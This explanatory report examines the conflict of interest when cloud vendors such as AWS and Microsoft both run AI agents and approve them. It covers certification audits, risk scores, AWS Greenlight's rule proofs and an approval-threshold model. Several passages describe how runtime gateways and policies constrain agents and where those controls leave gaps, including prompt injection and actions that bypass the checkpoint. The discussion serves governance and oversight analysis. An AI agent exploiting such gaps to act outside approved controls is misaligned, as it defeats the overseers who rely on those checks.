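# Conflicts of interest when cloud vendors both run AI agents and certify them as safe

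## Agent infrastructure and safety certificates

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or changing customer records, with little human direction. Companies often run their agents on systems rented from a cloud vendor such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Vendors also sell tools for supervising agents, and some review other firms' agents and award badges to those that pass. A vendor that does all of this has a conflict of interest, because its revenue could distort a judgement that other people rely on.

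A retailer with 200 support staff might want to deploy a customer-service agent from Zendesk, a maker of help-desk software. Here Zendesk is the developer, the retailer is the buyer and Microsoft is the vendor. Microsoft (2026) lists Zendesk among the outside developers whose agents work with Agent 365, its product for tracking agents and limiting what they can do. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month when bought on its own, and each licence covers one person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. If all 200 staff use the agent, Microsoft earns $3,000 a month from Agent 365 alone. If the retailer's security team also requires outside agents to pass Microsoft 365 Certification, Microsoft's own review programme, then Microsoft decides whether the retailer can deploy the agent and earns more if the agent is deployed.

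### The parts of agent infrastructure

Agent infrastructure consists of the computing, identity, connection and logging services that agents run on. AWS sells it as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and prices nearly every part separately, so the price list also shows what the infrastructure includes. The table gives the main list prices from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* as of December 2026.

| Part | What it does | Price |
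|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs the agent's code | From $0.1276 per processor-hour and $0.0169 per gigabyte-hour of memory |
| Identity | Establishes which agent is acting and manages its access | $0.010 per 1,000 requests; free through the runtime or gateway |
| Gateway | Carries the agent's calls to tools, models and other agents | $0.005 per 1,000 calls |
| Policy | Allows or refuses each call | $0.025 per 1,000 checks |
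| Registry | Lists an organisation's agents and tools | 5,000 records free, then $0.40 per 1,000 a month |
| Logs | Record what the agent did | By volume of data |

AWS runs agents in a runtime that isolates each session, such as one conversation with a customer, from the others. It bills by the second. In AWS's example, a support agent handles a million ten-minute sessions a month. The agent spends nine minutes of each session waiting for a model, a tool or a person, and AWS doesn't charge for the processor during that time. Processor and memory together cost about two-thirds of a cent per session, or $6,703 a month, before any charge for the AI model. For heavier work, customers can rent whole virtual servers for the standard price plus a 12% management fee (7.8% for some servers with graphics chips).

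Other systems need to know which agent is requesting access and what it is allowed to do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google gives each agent a unique cryptographic ID so that an administrator can trace every action to the agent that took it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs*, when a user first agrees that an agent may act on their behalf in an outside service such as Slack, AWS's identity service stores the resulting access token in a vault. The agent fetches the token whenever it needs it, and the user does not have to consent again until the token expires.

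Google's Agent Gateway is a checkpoint for traffic between users and agents, among agents, and from agents to tools. *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance* (Verma and Katkade, 2026) names fourteen outside security firms, including Okta and Palo Alto Networks, whose products work with it. Several of these products can inspect or block the traffic. A buyer can therefore rent Google's runtime and still have another company check what the agent does.

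Microsoft (2026) announced in November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch that May. Once an administrator connects a platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry with no change to their code. The figure therefore includes agents whether or not anyone has assessed them.

Logs hold the agent's steps, inputs, outputs and tool calls. They are cheap. In AWS's example, logging 200,000 runs a month produces 16 gigabytes of records and costs $6.50.

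AWS's hypothetical support agent makes ten tool calls per session, or ten million a month. At list prices, sending those calls through the gateway would cost $50 a month, and checking each one against policy would cost another $250. By this rough comparison, which AWS does not make itself, running the agent costs the customer about 22 times as much as those two services together.

Microsoft charges for Agent 365 per person, so the bill rises with the number of staff who work with agents but not with how much the agents do. The licence includes a registry, an audit log, and limits on the data and tools each agent can reach. It also includes rules that, in Microsoft's examples, expire inactive agents, flag those without an owner and block risky ones. Customers can also get Agent 365 in the Microsoft 365 E7 bundle, at $99 per user per month. Foley (2026) reported in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1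 for $99 Per User Per Month* that the bundle includes Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Google lets customers of its Gemini Enterprise product combine per-seat subscriptions with pay-as-you-go rates for computing, memory, storage and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), according to eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*. Google Cloud's *Gemini platform pricing* lists no fee for keeping a model in the company's model registry, and charges begin when the customer starts using the model.

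### One vendor, several roles

In the retailer's case, Microsoft both sold supervision and gave its approval. A large vendor usually has more roles than these two. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) described AWS's announcements at its re:Invent conference in December 2026: new chips and servers, OpenAI's GPT-6 on Bedrock (the AWS service that rents out AI models), and controls for agents, including a product called AWS Greenlight. AWS therefore sells computing, models and governance tools. It also develops its own Nova models and operates AWS Marketplace, where other firms sell software to AWS customers. In the keynote, chief executive Matt Garman said that customers who cannot trust agents will give them only small tasks.

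Microsoft also supplies prebuilt agents in Copilot and in Teams, its workplace chat program. Agent 365 manages these alongside agents from Zendesk, Genspark and other developers, so Microsoft competes with some of the firms whose products it reviews. It also rents out cloud PCs for agents to work on through Windows 365 for Agents, which entered preview in the United States in May 2026. Google Cloud similarly offers a studio for building agents, a runtime for running them, and identity, registry and gateway services that cover partners' agents as well as the customer's own.

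For any one agent, though, the roles can fall to different companies. A developer may build an agent on Amazon Bedrock while the buyer supervises it through Agent 365, in which case AWS earns the computing revenue and Microsoft the licence fee. Microsoft has been pushing towards this arrangement, and in November 2026 it began giving agents on other platforms, including Amazon's, Google's, Salesforce's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, an identity in Entra, its system for managing accounts and access. How much a vendor has at stake in an agent's approval therefore depends on which of these roles it holds for that agent, and a buyer would have to check each agent separately.

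### What counts as a certificate

Certification is a formal statement, made after an assessment, that a product meets stated requirements. Vendors sell several other things that a hurried buyer could mistake for certification.

A runtime control acts on what the agent is doing at that moment. Each time an agent calls a tool through AWS's gateway, AgentCore's policy service checks the call against the customer's rules and allows or refuses it. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at re:Invent, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." Such a control can be very useful, but it doesn't certify the agent or support any general claim about it. An agent could run under it for a year, attempting a forbidden payment every hour and being refused each time.

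Risk scores do describe the agent, but they can change at any time and need not have a pass mark. Microsoft's "dynamic agent risk", in preview since November 2026, is a continuously updated view of how risky each agent looks. Quality scores are similar. AWS sells automated evaluators that grade an agent's conversations on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, but the customer has to decide alone what score is good enough. In AWS's example, a customer pays $53.25 a month to have two evaluators grade 15,000 conversations.

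An audit report comes earlier in the assessment process than a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the field's international vocabulary, sets out the order of work. An assessor first gathers evidence about the product by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews whether that work was adequate, and someone decides whether it has shown that the product meets the requirements. Someone issues a statement, which ISO calls an attestation, only if the decision is positive. An audit is part of the evidence-gathering stage, and its report can show how far the product meets each requirement and where it falls short. A certificate comes at the end and records only that the product meets the requirements.

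ISO calls a maker's statement about its own product a declaration and reserves the word "certification" for statements by a third party. Ordinary commercial usage does not require a third party, so a "vendor certificate" is best understood loosely, as a certificate for an agent from the company that also sells the infrastructure the agent runs on. Such a certificate may or may not meet ISO's condition.

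Every attestation has a limited scope. A certificate on how an agent stores data, for example, does not cover whether the agent will obey a malicious instruction in an incoming email. ISO also notes that the assurance an attestation provides is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. ISO uses the term "surveillance" for repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid. Agents seem to need frequent surveillance, since a developer can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the product's name.

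### Who makes the assessment

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the product, and ISO's examples include the product's designers, owners, investors, advertisers and promoters. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is also doing first-party work. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as do purchasers, purchasing agents, consumer groups, and regulators when they act to protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

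The simplest case is a vendor that approves its own agent. This is a first-party assessment, so the resulting badge is a declaration, even if the vendor calls it a certification.

An assessment of another firm's agent is harder to classify, and a vendor could argue for any of the three types. ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Neither Microsoft nor Zendesk controls the other, so by that test Microsoft's approval of Zendesk's agent looks like third-party work. A vendor might instead say it screens products on its customers' behalf, as a purchasing agent does, which would make the assessment second-party. But a vendor that features the agent in its own marketplace is promoting it, and one that owns shares in the developer is an investor. ISO lists both promoters and investors among its first-party examples. Its definitions do not mention cloud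 marketplaces, so this last argument is an interpretation, but it fits the wording well. Under this interpretation, a certificate for an agent that the vendor also promotes is a first-party declaration, even though a different company wrote the agent.

Dividing the work of an assessment programme can also make its independence harder to judge. ISO calls whoever develops and maintains the programme's rules the scheme owner, who may carry out the assessments or leave them to others. A vendor could write the requirements and pay an outside laboratory to do the testing but still make the final decision itself, in which case only the evidence would be independent.

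Independence also does not guarantee impartiality, which ISO defines separately as objectivity about the outcome. ISO explains that this can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A cloud vendor can be free of a developer's control and still want the developer's agent to pass because that would help the vendor's own sales. ISO's definition of third-party assessment requires the assessor to be independent of the provider and to have no user interest, but it does not mention impartiality.

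Accreditation adds a check on impartiality. An authoritative body assesses the certifier, rather than the product, and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific kinds of assessment. The accreditation body's authority may come from a government, contracts or market acceptance, so buyers have reason to ask who backs it. Accreditation covers only the specified activities, so a certifier accredited to assess a company's information security would not thereby be accredited to judge how an agent behaves. Without accreditation for the task, a vendor could satisfy the wording of a third-party assessment even if no outside body had ever examined its impartiality.

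## What vendors' approvals of agents check

Suppose the retailer lets its customer-service agent issue refunds and wants each one to go to the person who paid for the order. An employee writes the rule as "refund the customer named on the order", but gift orders name the recipient. The agent's systems are secure and it has access only to what it needs, but it pays the wrong person whenever someone returns a gift because it follows the rule exactly. If the retailer makes 10,000 refunds a month and 6% are for gifts, the agent makes 600 wrong payments a month.

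The retailer might have had a Microsoft 365 Certification, a low risk score in Agent 365, or a proof from AWS Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against formal rules. These vendor approvals cover different things, and none establishes that the refund rule is the one the company meant.

### Microsoft 365 Certification

Microsoft 365 Certification is a security and privacy audit of software that works with Microsoft's office products. The programme includes agents, and Microsoft calls everything it reviews an "app". A developer that applies for the certificate must first have its identity verified by Microsoft and fill in a questionnaire about its own security and data handling. Microsoft says most developers can finish the questionnaire in an hour or less. Customers' administrators then see one of three labels, which *Microsoft 365 Certification* (Mawani, 2025) explains on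 a Microsoft blog.

| Label | What it tells a buyer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher Verified | The developer is who it claims to be | Microsoft's check of the developer's account |
| Publisher Attested | How the developer describes its own security | The developer's answers to the questionnaire |
| Microsoft 365 Certified | The app passed an audit against Microsoft's controls | The developer's evidence, after an analyst's review |

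The audit has two stages. The developer first has 14 days to submit diagrams, inventories, a recent penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) and a list of the permissions the app requests, with reasons. An analyst uses these to decide which systems and controls the audit will cover. Microsoft estimates that this stage is about 5% of the work. The developer then has 60 days to upload evidence for each of those controls, and the analyst reviews it and asks for revisions. The analyst can grant up to 60 more days for a good reason, such as a delayed penetration test.

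Most of the evidence is documents, such as written policies, system settings and change records. Analysts can also use screenshots, interviews and screen-sharing. Developers may reuse outside audits, such as an ISO 27001 certificate for information security, for the controls those audits covered. When an app runs on a rented cloud, the analyst needs external audit reports for the controls the cloud provider handles. For an agent on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, outside auditors therefore supply the evidence about the controls Microsoft handles.

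#### Scores and samples

Microsoft groups the controls into three domains: application security, operational security, and data handling and privacy. Each control has a score from 1 to 3, based on the risk of going without it. Each domain has a minimum passing percentage, which Microsoft says it will not disclose. A developer does not always have to meet every control.

The threshold can decide whether a developer passes. Suppose a domain has ten controls, five worth 3 points and five worth 1, for a total of 20. With a pass mark of 80%, a developer who missed four of the 1-point controls would pass with 16 points, and one who missed two of the 3-point controls would fail with 14. At 70%, both would pass. A buyer who sees only the badge can't tell which controls, if any, the developer missed. But Microsoft lets developers share their audit evidence with customers' administrators, and the box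 that permits this is ticked by default.

Some failings rule out approval whatever the score. They include requesting more access to Microsoft data than the app needs, letting administrators log in without multi-factor authentication, having no anti-malware defences, and lacking a privacy notice that complies with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. These minimum requirements are sensible, because a developer that fails one probably shouldn't be handling customer records.

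Microsoft's analysts check many of the operational controls on a sample of the developer's servers and other components. They take one component from a system of up to five, two from a system of six to ten, three from a system of 11 to 30, and four from anything larger. If 10 of 100 servers lacked a security patch, an analyst who picked four at random would have about a 65% chance of missing all ten. The analysts choose components to cover different operating systems, functions and locations, which should work better than random selection when the faulty servers are all of one kind. They can also enlarge the sample if they find discrepancies, but four is still a small sample for a large developer.

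The penetration test is wider and must cover the developer's whole public-facing system and, in most cases, its internal network. The developer fails automatically if the test finds certain weaknesses, such as guessable administrator accounts or SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Microsoft's list of these weaknesses seems written for websites and servers. It doesn't name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Some cases could fall under a catch-all for easily exploited weaknesses that expose a lot of personal data.

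A certificate lasts a year. If the developer has not completed recertification by the expiry date, Microsoft revokes the certificate and removes the badge. Between audits, developers must report significant changes to the app, and Microsoft depends on them to do so.

#### What the audit covers of an agent's behaviour

Two parts of the audit come closest to checking what an agent does. In one, analysts manually compare the developer's questionnaire with the permissions the app requests from Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches a customer's Microsoft 365 data. They ask for a business reason if the app seems to request too much access. This check limits the damage a misbehaving agent could do to email and files.

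Microsoft describes the other part, "Responsible AI", briefly. The developer answers questions about its use of AI. An analyst reads the answers alongside the app's manifest, a file that declares how the app connects to Microsoft's products. The analyst looks at how the app and Copilot interact and what actions they take for the customer, and approves the Responsible AI controls if the answers fit the app's expected functions and either Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard or guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. A final quality check follows. As Microsoft describes this review, an analyst could complete it without running the agent.

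The refund agent could pass all of these checks. Its permissions are correct, its servers are patched, and the developer can truthfully describe it as an agent that issues refunds under the customer's rules. The audit would also miss the error because an analyst examines the developer's product, perhaps months before the retailer buys it, and the retailer writes the refund rule after buying it.

Microsoft describes the badge in stronger terms than the procedure supports. Mawani wrote that certified apps and agents "meet Microsoft's highest standards", which is hard to reconcile with a scoring system that lets developers miss some controls. On an earlier page, Microsoft required developers to print a statement beside the logo telling customers to "rest assured" that Microsoft had validated the app's safe and secure handling of their data. That comes close to a guarantee, but it covers only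 data handling, not whether an agent will make good decisions.

#### Who assesses and who pays

Microsoft owns the scheme and sends developers to Claranet, an IT services company, for the assessment. Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification* describes the firm as Microsoft's appointed independent assessor. The developer signs a fixed-price agreement with Claranet for 6.5 days of consultancy, assessment and reporting, starting with a half-day workshop. Claranet's consultants then review the evidence, point out any gaps, and wait while the developer fixes them. They review the updated evidence and pass or fail the app. If it passes, Claranet recommends it to Microsoft for the badge.

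Claranet also sells the same developers advice on designing an app to meet the requirements, extra consultancy days for submissions that need more time, and penetration tests by its own security team at a day rate. Microsoft's rules require an independent company to carry out the penetration test. Claranet is independent of the developer, but when a developer buys the test from Claranet, Claranet judges its own team's work as part of assessing the app. If an app fails, Claranet tells the developer what further support is available to help it pass, although some other kinds of certification have rules that restrict firms from both advising and assessing the same client.

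The advantage of a fixed price is that nothing in Claranet's description of the arrangement ties the basic fee to a pass. Claranet still has to attract developers, and it tells them certification is "a commercial advantage" that will earn back what they spend.

Developers used to pay nothing for the audit. The earlier Microsoft page said Microsoft covered the entire cost if the developer could submit all the evidence, and Microsoft's site for developers invited them to "Join today for free!" Microsoft offered the free audit when web apps were still in a private preview of the programme, and the current rules list them as eligible. The companies being assessed now pay instead of Microsoft, which owns the scheme, but neither Microsoft nor Claranet gives a date for the change on these pages.

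Penetration testing is the only part still free under Microsoft's current rules. Microsoft pays for up to 12 days of it for developers who do not already commission such tests, once an analyst has approved their evidence for half of the controls in scope. Claranet, however, advertises testing only as a paid extra, so a developer would need to ask which terms apply.

Microsoft also offers a faster route, but only for apps that run on Azure. Its App Compliance Automation Tool, which is in public preview, gathers part of the evidence automatically and produces daily compliance reports. A developer whose agent runs on AWS can earn the same badge but has to assemble more of the evidence by hand.

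It is less clear whether Microsoft's own agents go through the same audit. Mawani says the programme evaluates third-party apps and does not mention Microsoft's agents. Microsoft may well hold its own agents to stricter internal standards. But a retailer choosing between Zendesk's agent and one of Microsoft's cannot assume that both have had this review, and the lack of a badge on Microsoft's agent does not mean that it failed.

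### Risk scores

Agent 365 updates its view of agents' risk continuously, so it is much more current than an annual audit. A customer can turn this view into a kind of approval by blocking every agent that looks too risky. Microsoft would then measure the risk, and the customer would choose the cut-off. If the retailer blocked only the riskiest 1% of its agents, the only endorsement the other 99% would have is a score below the retailer's cut-off.

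Whether a score would expose the refund error depends on which signals it uses. Signs of a security problem, such as an agent trying to open files it has never used before, would not reveal the error, because each wrong refund is an ordinary call to an approved tool by an agent with valid credentials. After a month of such calls, the wrong payments would be part of the agent's normal pattern. Complaints from people who never received their money would be a far better signal. A score that included them might rise, but only after the retailer had made some of the wrong payments.

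### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight in preview on December 1, 2026. In the re:Invent keynote, Garman presented it as a way to decide when a company can let an agent work alone. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* that, for Garman, trust depends on whether a customer can "confidently sign-off" on letting an agent do so. The customer therefore gives the approval, relying on a proof that AWS supplies.

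Garman argues that a proof is needed because small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that errs once in every 1,000 steps seems reliable, but its chance of completing a 1,000-step task without a mistake is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives this figure, which Garman rounded to about 35%. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and corrects one. It still explains why AWS doesn't want to rely on testing alone, since testers try only the situations they think of.

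#### From plain language to logic

Greenlight initially blocks the agent from using any tools or reaching any network destinations. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the customer's team then decides which connections to allow and selects source material, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A large language model uses this material to draft policies. Automated reasoning software, which works out what follows logically from a set of rules and assumptions, then looks for conflicts between the policies and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and it approves the policies before Greenlight enforces them.

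The retailer's refund rule might come out of this process looking something like the following (a simplified illustration, not AWS's own notation):

> Allow refund(order, payee, amount) if returned(order) and payee = name(order) and amount ≤ price(order).

Once the rule is in this form, software can search for a counterexample, meaning a sequence of calls that the rule allows but that breaks a requirement the company has stated. Suppose the retailer also requires that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. Refunding $40 twice for a $40 jumper is then a counterexample. The rule allows each call because neither refund exceeds the price, but the customer receives $80.

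The team can fix the rule by making it count earlier refunds in the same task, so that refunds on the order, including the new one, can't total more than the price. The total starts at zero and no permitted call can take it above the price, so no sequence of calls within the task can either. The search then finds no counterexample. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Lichtenberg that this is what AWS means by a proof. A tester might easily have tried a hundred single refunds without thinking to refund the same order twice.

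At run time, Greenlight's policies act outside the agent, in either AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. The agent cannot change them. If a customer's message tricks the agent into attempting a forbidden refund, the gateway still blocks the call. AgentCore's policy service already worked this way before Greenlight, with rules written in Cedar, AWS's language for access policies.

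Analyst Frank Dickson of Dickson Research made the same point in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, and noted that in April Microsoft had released an open-source toolkit with a similar gatekeeping role. Dickson credits Greenlight with searching every order of tool calls for a violation before a rule takes effect. Its rules can also depend on what has already happened in a task, as the repaired refund rule does. It can also find permissions that look harmless separately but are dangerous together, such as access to customer records and the ability to send email outside the company.

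#### What the proof leaves out

Bice told Lichtenberg that the technology lets people "mathematically prove that an agent would behave a particular way", but the proof covers only which actions the rules allow. The agent can still choose badly among those actions. It might refund $5 when the customer was owed $40, and a rule that sets only an upper limit would allow it. It could also give a customer false information about the returns policy in an ordinary reply, which involves no tool call for the gateway to check.

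The proof also rests on assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS with documenting frankly. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they have done. If the refund system sent $40 but reported a failure, the repaired rule would not count the $40 and would allow a second payment. The proof also does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling, and some checks are inconclusive. Greenlight examines an agent's access only for the runtime and gateway that the customer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different gateway. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech, adds that the protection holds only if every relevant action passes through the checkpoint.

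Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reported AWS's position more generously. By that account, if Greenlight can show that a policy holds in one scenario, customers can trust it in any situation and need to test each rule only once. This misdescribes the method, because a proof covers every case in a model of the system from the start, rather than extending one good result to other cases, and it covers no case that the model omits. A single check also wouldn't last long, because Greenlight proposes rule changes after deployment, based on the agent's recent activity, and a changed rule needs a new proof.

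Translating English into logic is harder. AWS has used automated reasoning on its own systems for more than a decade, for example to determine whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. That question is already precise, but business policies often aren't. Dickson points out that most companies keep theirs in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Bellamkonda observes that a finance department can set a refund limit, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

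Bice's example has this difficulty. An airline tells its refund agent never to leave a passenger stranded, and Bice said that if the search finds no counterexample, no passenger can be left stranded. But somebody first has to define "stranded" in terms of tool calls. A reasonable rule would let the agent cancel a ticket only after the booking system has confirmed another seat. The agent could follow that rule and still strand a passenger by booking a flight that leaves two days later from an airport 100 miles away.

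AWS has tried to make writing the rules easier, and Bice told Lichtenberg that the goal is "no PhD required". Customers will still need people who know the business well. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reported that Garman told the consulting firms that work with AWS that customers "need your help" to implement the new tools. The service should work best where precise rules already exist. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to use it to check agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

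Greenlight would prevent the refund agent's double refunds but not its wrong payments. The rule sends money to the person named on the order, and Greenlight can prove that no permitted sequence of calls sends it to anyone else. That proof would be correct, but all 600 payments a month would still go to the wrong people. In Dickson's view, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent with itself but not that it is the right one. Greenlight could find the mistake if the retailer separately stated that refunds must go to whoever paid, because a gift order would then be a counterexample. But a retailer that had thought of gift orders would probably have written the rule correctly.

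The preview of blocked calls gives the team a better chance of catching the mistake. If an earlier agent had correctly refunded the people who paid, its logs would contain calls that the new rule forbids. Greenlight would show the team these calls before the rule took effect, and someone might notice that they were all for gifts. If the logs came from an agent that was already refunding the recipients, the preview would show nothing wrong, and the language model might even write the mistake into the new policy.

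## How income from running agents can bias approval

Microsoft's analysts would learn more about an agent if they ran it on realistic tasks before approving it. These tests would cost money, and Microsoft could lose income from any agent that failed them, so whoever at Microsoft decides whether to add them is also deciding about revenue.

### Having a conflict and acting on it

In an influential definition from medicine, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest (*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, 1993). The primary interest is whatever the professional has a duty to serve, such as a patient's health. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be promotion, fame or a favour to a friend. When a vendor certifies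 an agent, the primary interest is a correct judgement about whether the agent meets the requirements, and the secondary interest is the income the vendor will earn if customers run it.

There is usually nothing wrong with a secondary interest, such as a doctor's income or a cloud company's profit. It becomes a problem when it has more weight in a decision than the primary interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, explains that rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship.

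A vendor has a conflict of interest as soon as it both certifies agents and earns money from running them, even if it makes every decision correctly. It acts on the conflict only if the money affects a decision. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, use "corruption" for cases in which secondary interests override primary ones. They also warn that conflict rules can miss dangerous arrangements or forbid harmless ones.

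The National Academies argue against judging doctors by their record of decisions while ignoring their finances, and the same objections apply if a vendor asks buyers to judge it that way. Outsiders can rarely discover why someone made a decision, most of the people affected cannot tell whether it was right, and experts who can tell may find out only after the damage. Many decisions also have plausible reasons on both sides. If an agent misses a pass mark by one point and an analyst accepts a late document that makes up the difference, a buyer would have to trust the analyst's reasons.

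### From approval to income

The argument that this conflict makes vendors too lenient has five premises:

1. A vendor earns money when customers run agents.
2. Approval leads customers to run more of them.
3. That income matters to the people who control approval.
4. Much of the harm from a wrong approval falls on others.
5. The vendor's concern for its reputation does not make up the difference.

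The first premise is clearly true, although the companies' headline results do not report income from agents separately. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $76.8 billion of revenue under "Agents and Infra" for the quarter to September 2026. That category includes Azure and Microsoft 365 and makes up 83% of the company's revenue, so most of the $76.8 billion could be unrelated to agents.

Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, and that they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous three quarters combined. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a "flywheel" in which customers move their data to AWS, run AI models near that data, and then need more computing, storage and networking, partly for the tools their agents use. AWS can therefore earn more from an agent than the charges for running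 it.

Microsoft is also moving towards charging for use. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in one quarter. Microsoft scheduled this billing to switch on by default from December 1 for the Copilot licences it sells to smaller businesses, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that Microsoft does not want customers to waste tokens, but he also said that combining usage charges with subscriptions raises average revenue per user.

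A vendor's financial stake in approving an agent depends on how it charges. AWS bills by the second, so it loses income whenever a customer drops an agent. But if the retailer's 200 staff already have Agent 365 licences, Microsoft earns nothing more from them by approving Zendesk's agent, though approval might help persuade the retailer to renew. A marketplace fee depends on the sale, so a vendor that took 3% of a $100,000 subscription would earn $3,000 even if the buyer hardly used the agent.

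Vendors' executives support the second premise. Mzekandaba reported Garman as saying that customers commonly cite lack of trust as their reason for keeping agents out of production. In Microsoft's quarterly results, Nadella said the company was "earning trust through agent safety and security" and turning its innovation into growing adoption. Microsoft's *ME7/A365* (2026), a guide for its resellers, describes Agent 365 as a way for security departments to "accelerate adoption safely".

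These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because executives who sell governance tools have an obvious reason to say that governance increases sales. They also concern controls and supervision in general, and a certificate might have a much smaller effect. A failed review costs the vendor all the income from an agent if the retailer's security team refuses to deploy uncertified agents, but nothing if the retailer would have deployed it anyway.

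A shortage of computing capacity also reduces what a vendor loses by refusing an agent. Jassy said of AI chips, "Almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up." While the shortage lasts, AWS can sell the chip capacity a rejected agent would have used to another customer. This applies less to the agent's own code, which often runs on ordinary processors.

There is less public evidence on whether the income matters to the people who control approval. An analyst on a fixed salary may gain nothing when an agent passes, but the executives who set the analyst's budget and can change the pass mark are probably also responsible for growth. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a group inside Arthur Andersen whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's top leaders overruled the group's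 recommendations about Enron. Executives with sales targets at a cloud vendor could likewise overrule conscientious reviewers.

The vendor might bear little of the harm from the retailer's wrong refunds. If they average $40 each, the agent sends $24,000 a month to the wrong people. The retailer and its customers bear that loss, while Microsoft still collects $3,000 a month for Agent 365.

Contracts and courts determine how much of a larger loss the vendor would have to cover, and an industry can lobby to reduce its share. Moore and colleagues note that American accounting firms generously supported a 1995 law on securities fraud. Before the law, investors could in principle recover their whole loss from an auditor even if others were at fault too. Afterwards, auditors were generally liable only in proportion to their responsibility.

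### An illustrative approval threshold

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. Suppose a vendor will earn a margin *M* if it approves an agent. Let *q* be the chance that the agent causes serious harm, *H* the size of the harm, and *s* the share of the harm that the vendor has to pay for. Let *d* be the chance that people blame the vendor, and *K* the future profit it loses if they do. A vendor that cared only about its own money would approve the agent when

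> M > q(sH + dK)

The right-hand side is the vendor's expected loss. The vendor's approval threshold, the highest chance of serious harm at which it still approves, is therefore M / (sH + dK).

Suppose the vendor's margin from running an agent is $300,000 and the agent could cause $10 million in harm. If the harm occurs, the vendor would pay 2% of it in compensation, or $200,000. It would also have a 30% chance of being blamed, and the damage to its reputation would then cost it $2 million, so its expected reputational loss is $600,000. The vendor therefore approves any agent with less than a 37.5% chance of causing the harm ($300,000 / $800,000).

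That is far too high for everyone else. If the agent's total benefit is $1 million, including the vendor's margin, approval is worthwhile overall only when the chance of a $10 million harm is below 10%. (This leaves out the vendor's lost business, assuming rivals gain it.) On average, an agent with a 20% chance of causing the harm would still be worth $140,000 to the vendor, but everyone together, including the vendor's customers, would lose $1 million.

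The vendor's threshold is too high because the vendor receives 30% of the benefit but bears only 8% of the harm, including the harm to its reputation. The threshold would be right if the vendor bore 30% of the harm. With the same risk to its reputation, it would then have to pay for 24% of the harm directly, which is 12 times its original direct share.

The table shows how the threshold changes when one figure changes and the rest stay the same. In the last row, an independent certifier replaces the vendor.

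| Case | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for everyone together | 10% |
| Vendor with the original figures | 37.5% |
| Vendor that can replace two-thirds of the lost margin with other sales | 12.5% |
| Vendor with a 10% chance of blame | 75% |
| Vendor that pays 24% of the harm | 10% |
| Vendor that would lose $71 million from blame | 1.4% |
| Certifier paid $20,000 only for a pass | 3.3% |

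The $300,000 margin is an assumption, but AWS's prices give a rough idea of how large an agent would have to be to earn it. AWS's hypothetical support agent handles a million sessions a month and would cost the customer about $84,000 a year in runtime, gateway and policy charges, not including the model. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income on $46.0 billion in sales in the third quarter, a margin of 39%. At that average margin, AWS would earn about $33,000 a year from the agent, so earning $300,000 would take about nine years, an agent nine times as busy, or large model charges. A vendor that earned only $33,000 and faced the same possible losses would stop approving agents at about 4%, which is too strict if the total benefit is still $1 million. Income from running agents therefore makes a vendor too lenient only when it is large compared with the vendor's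 possible losses.

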